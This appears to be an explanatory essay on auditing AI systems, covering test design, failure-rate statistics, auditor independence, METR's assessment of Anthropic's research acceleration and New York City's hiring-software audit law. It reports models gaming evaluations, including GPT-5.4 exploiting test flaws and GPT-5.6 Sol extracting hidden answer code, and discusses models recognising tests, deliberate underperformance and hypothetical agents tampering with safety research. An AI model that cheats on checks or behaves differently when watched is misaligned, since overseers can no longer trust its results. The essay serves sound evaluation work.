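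Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tells nurses how much of a drug to give. The company claims that fewer than 1% of its answers contain a dangerous dose, and an auditor wants to check that claim.

The auditor first has to make the claim precise enough to test. "Dangerous dose" could mean only a dose that is too high, or it could also include one too low to treat a serious infection. The network advises measuring separate skills separately, since the chatbot might give every standard dose correctly but make mistakes when it adjusts one for a child's weight. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators decide on the experiments and draft the report before they receive the model. This makes it harder for them to change the criterion after seeing the results.

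The auditor then records exactly what it is testing. The chatbot consists of a model, hidden instructions, a drug database it can search, and a filter that blocks doses above a set maximum. The auditor tests the chatbot with the filter on, as nurses use it, and again with the filter off to learn how much safety depends on the filter. Recording only the model's name is not enough, because two cloud companies can offer the same model with different abilities, for instance if one has compressed it to save money. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from Singapore's institute on testing whole systems, which includes scoring how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Scoring both can show when the chatbot guessed the right dose without checking the database.

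To choose questions, the auditor can start with public tests, such as pharmacy exams, and read some of the questions. A multiple-choice exam may show what the chatbot knows, but not how it responds to a hurried nurse who forgets to mention a patient's kidney disease. A test is also of little use for comparing models if every good model scores close to 100%. The auditor could have pharmacists answer the same questions to judge whether the chatbot's score is good or poor.

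The software around the model, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools and memory, and controls whether it can retry a failed step. GPT-5.5, for example, did better in long cyberattack exercises when the harness preserved the relevant parts of its earlier work. OpenAI recommends choosing a harness that suits the claim being tested. To compare two systems, the auditor keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same and chooses the harness in advance. To find out the most a system can do, the auditor uses the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. For the nurses' chatbot, the hospital's own setup is best because the claim is about ordinary use.

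Auditors often adjust the wording and settings before the main test. If they make these adjustments using the same questions that produce the final score, the score will probably be too high, because the setup will suit those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting the setup, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, only about 50 would produce the final score, so a small test may need a different split.

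After a short run to catch bugs, the auditor asks each question several times, because a model can answer differently each time, even with its randomness setting at zero. How the auditor should combine the results depends on the claim being tested. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a cyberattack, its average score is 5%, but an attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. At $10 per attempt, each success would cost $200 on average, which a criminal might consider cheap.

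Software can check a numerical answer, such as a dose, against a reference answer. To grade longer advice, auditors often give another AI model detailed scoring rules and compare a sample of its marks with human marks. People should also read the records of failed and unusual runs, since an apparent mistake may be a formatting error.

The analysis should show how much the score could vary by chance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may not be any better.

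### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the auditor asks the chatbot 300 questions and finds no dangerous doses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one answer is safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure would raise this bound to about 1.6%, and the auditor could no longer confirm the company's claim.

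An auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. A test with 300 questions would have only a 3% chance of catching at least one.

The calculation fails if the test questions don't resemble real ones. Suppose all 300 questions are about adults, but 10% of nurses' questions are about children, and the chatbot gets 20% of those dangerously wrong. The real failure rate is then at least 2%, even if the chatbot never makes a mistake about adults. Asking 30,000 more questions about adults would make the result look more certain but no more accurate. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a testing standard from the US standards agency, likewise warns that evaluators must base probabilistic findings on samples that allow them to generalise.

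Repeating questions can also create false confidence. If the auditor asks 30 questions ten times each and the chatbot always answers a question the same way, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. Missed failures weaken the result too. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous answers, 300 trials with no detected failures rule out rates above about 2% instead of 1%.

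### What else can distort a result?

An auditor can miss a dangerous ability if the test setup is too weak or the system refuses the task. In cyberattack exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a score as a lower bound when performance is still rising. But an auditor who assumes an unrealistically large budget may exaggerate the threat from ordinary attackers.

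Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 suggested that it could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted those successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same test harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. METR disclosed at the top of its account that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it.

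Leaked questions can also inflate scores. Old pharmacy exams may be in the chatbot's training data, and an agent with internet access can look up the answers. An auditor can check whether a model already knows details of a task before attempting it, or compare its scores on shared and private questions, as SecureBio does. ISED warns that withholding a few questions offers little protection, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

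AI graders make mistakes that a larger sample will not average out. Suppose a chatbot gives five dangerous answers in 1,000, and the grader catches all five but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The grader will flag about 25 answers, or 2.5%, and the chatbot will appear to fail a test it should have passed. Pharmacists could check the flagged answers, but they should also check some of the unflagged answers in case the grader missed a dangerous one.

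An update can make even a careful test out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that the new model scored 12 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of its tests of AI agents. The auditor should report the exact version and test date, and repeat at least part of the test after a major change. The developer also has to tell the auditor about changes that customers cannot see, such as a new filter or new hidden instructions.

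### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise tests. They showed 12 models 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the user had a real problem to solve. They calculated how often a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

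The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores do not measure how often models think about being tested when no one asks. The writing style of the model that wrote a conversation also affected the ratings. Models from every family rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use, which could distort comparisons between models.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling them they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their success rates substantially,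 with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

These tests made the models look less safe than they were in practice, whereas the usual worry is that models behave well only when they think someone is watching. The gaps between test results and behavior in practice were largest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective. For example, an agent might assume that a test measures persistence and ignore a warning it would normally obey.

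Some AI systems may cheat less when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 in a single line that a task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model then cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the results very tentative, and the line also hinted at what the test measured. Even so, an auditor who saw only the 7% could badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in ordinary use.

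Auditors increasingly report signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested, alongside their results. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison cases. This makes its high scores weaker evidence that it would not deliberately underperform outside a test.

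A model may also recognise that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic examined its models' internal computations and found that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect of this awareness.

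One remedy is to make a test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes taking real conversations, removing details that identify users, and having a new model continue them. This also helps make the test questions more representative. However, an outside auditor needs the developer's records to do it, and the earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model. When Li and colleagues had new models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, traces of the original model's style remained.

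With white-box access, auditors can also adjust a model's internal computations so that it behaves as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment where this worked on a model trained to act differently during tests. If none of these methods works well enough, the auditor can decline to reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

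### Can an independent auditor share the developer's blind spots?

Suppose a regulator appoints and pays the auditor of the nurses' chatbot, so the auditor has no financial tie to the company. If the auditor grades the chatbot's answers with the same AI model that powers it, the grader will probably make many of the same mistakes about doses and mark those answers as correct. If the auditor also samples from logs that the company can edit, the company could delete the dangerous answers first.

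In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, proposed grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three counts:

| Grade | Parties | AI model and software used for checking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
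| 1 | A second team with the same managers | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes are detectable |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed rules that anyone can rerun, and an independent route to the data | Records from a secure enclave or similar system, which the provider cannot fabricate |

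An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. The regulator's auditor in the example would score 3 for the parties but 0 for the model, so the overall grade would be 0. If the developer does not reveal which model it uses, the auditor can score at most 1 for the model.

Auditors use a different model as the grader because a second check helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose the chatbot and the grader each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of faults. If 90% of their misses have a shared cause, both miss about 9%, and the grader catches only about one in ten of the faults the chatbot missed. Adding more copies of the same grader barely helps.

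Using models from several companies reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent information as two separate judges. Those judges assessed written answers, so the figure may differ for audits. A person or a simple program that recalculates each dose could be a better check than another chatbot.

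The other detection rates in the proposal come from a model, not from real audits, and the exact figures depend on the model's assumed values. In the model, an outside firm that uses the developer's own model family catches 8.9% of the hardest faults, while an internal team with a different model and better evidence catches 51.6%. The overall grade can mislead, because the internal team would detect more than some audits with a higher grade, so readers should see all three grades.

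The grades also do not show whether the evidence is complete. A company could give the auditor genuine, tamper-proof logs from the day shift and leave out those from the night shift. Ghanem and Al-Bander would require each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

Existing rules mostly deal with the parties to an audit. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, regulates certifiers' impartiality but not which AI models they use for checking or whether someone could have altered the logs. Even a careful auditor may rely on the developer's technology. During its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR used Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Under the proposal, any such analysis that supported an important conclusion would score poorly unless a person or a different system repeated it.

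### Which test details should stay secret?

ISED recommends publishing as much as possible. Besides the public and the developer, it names governments and other trusted bodies as a third audience, which can receive more sensitive details under suitable controls.

| Detail | What to do with it | The case for doing so |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the intended use | Publish | A hospital can see whether the test applies to its patients |
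| Model version, settings, tools, safeguards and test date | Publish | Others can repeat the test or see that an update has overtaken it |
| Harness, budget and number of attempts | Publish, except details that would help an attacker | Readers can judge whether a better setup might change the result |
| Scoring rules, AI grader and human checks | Publish | Readers can look for grading errors |
| Uncertainty, refusals, cheating and signs of evaluation awareness | Publish | Readers can judge how far to trust the score |
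| Ordinary test questions | Publish examples and keep most back | Developers could train future models on the full set |
| Questions with dangerous biological or cyber details | Share only with vetted people who need them | The questions or answers could help someone cause harm |
| Working attacks on safeguards | Give to the developer and, where appropriate, a government institute | The developer can repair the flaw, while publication would help attackers |

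Outsiders can't find mistakes in test questions that auditors keep private. OpenAI says broken questions are common enough for evaluators to treat them as a standard risk. A wrong dose in the answer key could make a safe chatbot fail or a dangerous one pass. Auditors could reduce this risk by having a trusted outside specialist inspect the private questions. They could then publish the specialist's findings and explain how they wrote and checked the questions. They could also publish questions they have replaced, provided these contain nothing dangerous.

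## How does an auditor check a company's safety claims?

A test measures what one AI system does, but developers usually defend their decisions with broader claims, for example that their models pose little risk of catastrophe. Apollo Research wants developers to have third parties verify these claims or assess whole training runs. In a claim-based assessment, the developer states a claim and the auditor decides in advance what would confirm or refute it. The auditor then gathers evidence and reports a verdict and its limits.

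Suppose a developer claims that its AI agents did not tamper with its safety research in the past six months. The auditor and the developer first have to agree on which agents the claim covers and what counts as tampering. One confirmed case of an agent deleting an unfavourable test result would refute the claim, but confirming it is harder. If the agents completed two million tasks and the auditor finds no tampering in a random 3,000 of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, by the calculation used earlier for the nurses' chatbot. There could still have been up to about 2,000 cases. If the records were complete and would have revealed tampering, the auditor could report that it was rare, but not that it never happened.

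As with preregistration, settling the criteria first keeps the auditor from fitting them to the results. OpenAI also thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test was meant to check. The claim determines what the auditor needs to see. For example, to judge whether training could have taught a model to scheme (pursue its own goals while pretending to cooperate), Apollo would examine versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

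Every safety claim also depends on assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists several, including that the developer has considered all the serious threats, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They thought developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions, so their rule could have stopped some frontier development at the time.

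Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough threats, which is one of the assumptions Barnett and Thiergart had in mind. The third is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, based on its earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and its alignment tests. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if their weaknesses differ, but not if, for example, the same problem stays hidden from the same tests in both old and new models. Numbering the claims makes it easier for an auditor to find and challenge a step like this.

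### Which evidence could the company shape?

The table ranks five kinds of evidence, starting with the kind that a company would find hardest to shape.

| Evidence | How the company could shape it | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own tests | Supply a different version of the model, or train it on similar questions | Keep the questions private and verify the version |
| Raw records, such as logs and test scores | Leave some out, or run only favourable tests | Choose the sample and look for gaps |
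| Internal documents | Write them with outside readers in mind | Prefer documents that predate the audit, and compare them with the records |
| Interviews | Choose who speaks, or make staff afraid to be candid | Choose the interviewees and speak to them privately |
| The company's word | Leave out awkward facts, or make a false statement | Ask specific questions and look for other evidence |

Evidence that ranks low here can still be informative. An engineer's remark can reveal a problem that no test would have found, and the auditor can then look for it in the records. Even a company's own statements have some value if the auditor asks precise questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. A false answer to a precise question is also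 easier to expose later than a vague reassurance.

Staff surveys have much the same weaknesses as interviews, and small changes in the question can change the answer. In a survey about AI tools by METR (2026), participants reported a median increase of 3 times in their speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that even these increases were as large as reported.

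### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, for example, combined these kinds of evidence in its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. It wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the question from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic.

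Anthropic gave METR data on computing power and on two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and reinforcement learning. It also shared test scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list of what it received, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

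Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself. For the company's newest models, METR therefore relied on test scores that Anthropic supplied and lacked the evidence that would have been hardest for the company to shape. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks later, reports results from METR's own tests of public models. These results also pointed to rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research, but they cannot confirm the scores of models that only Anthropic has used.

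It is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. In August, the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, so a higher estimate was awkward. But its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid progress supported that argument. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public in November, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and investors might welcome faster progress.

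METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how it allocates computing power. The company promises that independent evaluators will monitor such metrics, but until they do, the public has to rely on the company's own reporting.

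### What "1.9 times as fast" means

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI ability. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the score would rise almost as much in one year as it previously did in two.

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
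|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices about the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1, which would mean progress had hardly accelerated, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

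METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does. The best models are also approaching the highest possible scores on Anthropic's tests.

METR had access to unreleased models, and adding recent ones raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The unreleased models also make it harder to believe that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the pace, which Mowshowitz notes someone could argue from public models alone. METR also knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, whereas an outsider sees only release dates.

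METR's overall judgement of about 2 also took account of non-public evidence, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can say clearly what a good answer is. A model that improves twice as fast at these tasks may not improve as fast at choosing a research question or judging whether a surprising result matters.

### How much of the change was due to AI?

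METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this figure substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. In the published interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research as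 a whole may speed up by less than individual work does, because a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much faster researchers would need to be. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the unredacted report. The calculation has three steps:

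1. A model's abilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses that compute. If only efficiency has accelerated, it must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress.
2. Finding more efficient methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, 2 to 3 times as many discoveries need 2² to 3² times as much labour, which is 4 to 9 times.
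3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Cotra's result is close to the 12 times that staff reported in the polls, but it depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. If labour accounted for two-thirds of the discovery process instead of half, the same step would give about 3 to 5 times. Cotra also describes the estimate as very uncertain.

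### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic said it removed most of METR's most informative evidence because the evidence could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible for some of this material. A competitor could use an estimate of how much Anthropic had gained from better algorithms to decide where to invest. But the same information can be both a commercial secret and a safety secret, so readers cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction. METR reported Anthropic's reason but, according to Brinsa, did not endorse it.

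METR's table lists the evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions rely on the missing evidence. The following summary, which draws on Bot Mutiny and Cotra, lets readers do much the same.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The combined test scores and METR's analysis of them | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
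| AI accounts for about 80% of the change | The figure, with some remarks from interviews | METR's reasons for believing it |
| There is no obvious bottleneck in the next year | The conclusion | Details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts |

Readers can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, since every estimate METR published is above 1. They have less reason to be sure that the pace has doubled. The 80% figure and the conclusion about bottlenecks depend almost entirely on trust in METR. The conclusion about bottlenecks may matter most, because it bears on whether progress will accelerate further. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and it disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

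Readers cannot tell from the table whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second auditor with the same access could check METR's reasoning and publish only whether it agreed, without revealing anything that would help a competitor.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits. Outsiders rarely report on unreleased models. But the deeper access came with heavier redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR could state that, apart from those it noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions.

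### Low risk and an early warning

METR wrote a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Those two findings are compatible, because an early warning threshold should give a company time to prepare before the risk becomes high. Cotra describes what appears to be the same threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A company crosses it if two conditions hold:

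- Its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's own work on that research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version of its report than in the public one that it was below the threshold. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold.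 An auditor who had seen only the public report could not have raised this objection.

By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't establish whether it had, because the threshold uses a different baseline, Anthropic's fastest sustained rate of progress. METR compared recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and said its estimate might be too high for several reasons, including that this earlier rate may have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic's fastest sustained rate had been 20% above METR's baseline, 1.9 times that baseline would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate.

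Anthropic also writes the thresholds, and it had updated this one since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it could also revise one to avoid exceeding it. An auditor should therefore check the company's claims against both the old and new versions.

The finding of low risk was almost four months old when METR published it, and it covers only the July models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reported that the company rated this risk as low with noticeably less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests.

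### How METR's reviews changed

METR's list of updates contains five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first, METR (2025) reviewed the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could see which parts of the case they could check.

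METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. In a survey of ten people, for example, one such mistake would change the result by ten percentage points.

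METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations had since indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. A company's conclusion can therefore be right even when the evidence it presents is inadequate. METR reported both its agreement and the inadequacy of the evidence. Reporting the agreement alone would have led readers to overestimate the quality of Anthropic's evidence, and they might have thought the model dangerous if they had read only the criticism.

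| | Review of the February report | Review of the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 8 May 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Extra evidence | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | The private report and extensive data from METR's work at Anthropic |
| View of the risk | Very low, as Anthropic claimed | Low, as Anthropic claimed |
| Main disagreement | The report's evidence was inadequate | The models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

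METR had also objected in May that the February report left out an intermediate danger, in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do the work alone. By November, this danger was the main subject of METR's assessment. METR had also asked Anthropic in May to report better early indicators of progress, and the figure of 1.97 later came from one of the company's leading indicators.

Anthropic planned to revise the February report in response, so METR wrote a second review of the expected changes. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to start with the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. In November, METR could at least describe every redaction that was important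 to its conclusions.

However, access did not improve steadily. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They called their work relatively lightweight, and they had started it before Anthropic announced better access for evaluators. METR therefore scrutinized the misalignment part of the August report much less than the other main part it reviewed, on automated research, even though several of the eight misalignment claims could be properly checked only with logs, training records or new tests.

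## What happened where the law required independent audits?

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic agreed. Two laws give companies less choice. New York City bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The EU requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Researchers have studied the New York law closely since the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

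### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) makes employers and employment agencies responsible for arranging an audit of software they use to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The vendor that built the software has no such duty, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. A vendor may still hire an independent auditor, and a customer can rely on that audit if it gave the auditor its own data or is using the software for the first time.

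The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and interviews and references 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer using the same software probably doesn't need one if it gives the score and the interview 40% each.

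An independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement and must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, it can't work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the software, or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. There is also no cooling-off period, so someone who left the vendor last week after working on a different product could qualify. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same incentives as in Gujarat.

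Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their websites. It gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the software. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The required tests cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can leave out age and disability. Auditors also aren't required to check whether the software picks people who do the job well. Employers don't have to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

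### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The invented figures below show why the combinations matter.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
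| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |

The software selects 50% of all men and 42.5% of all women, a ratio of 0.85. Comparing all White applicants with all Black applicants also gives 0.85. Only the table that combines sex and race shows how low the selection rate is for Black women.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful difference. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

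Some software scores applicants without selecting any. For this software, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. In another invented example, 500 men and 500 women apply, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 65 of them are men, the selection rates are 13% for men and 7% for women, for a ratio of 0.54.

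A single selection can also change a small group's ratio substantially. In the city's own worked example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some misleading figures, but the smallest groups may get no information about how the software treats them.

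### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about low-paid work.

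| | Employers checked | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers with New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Employers without such jobs open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

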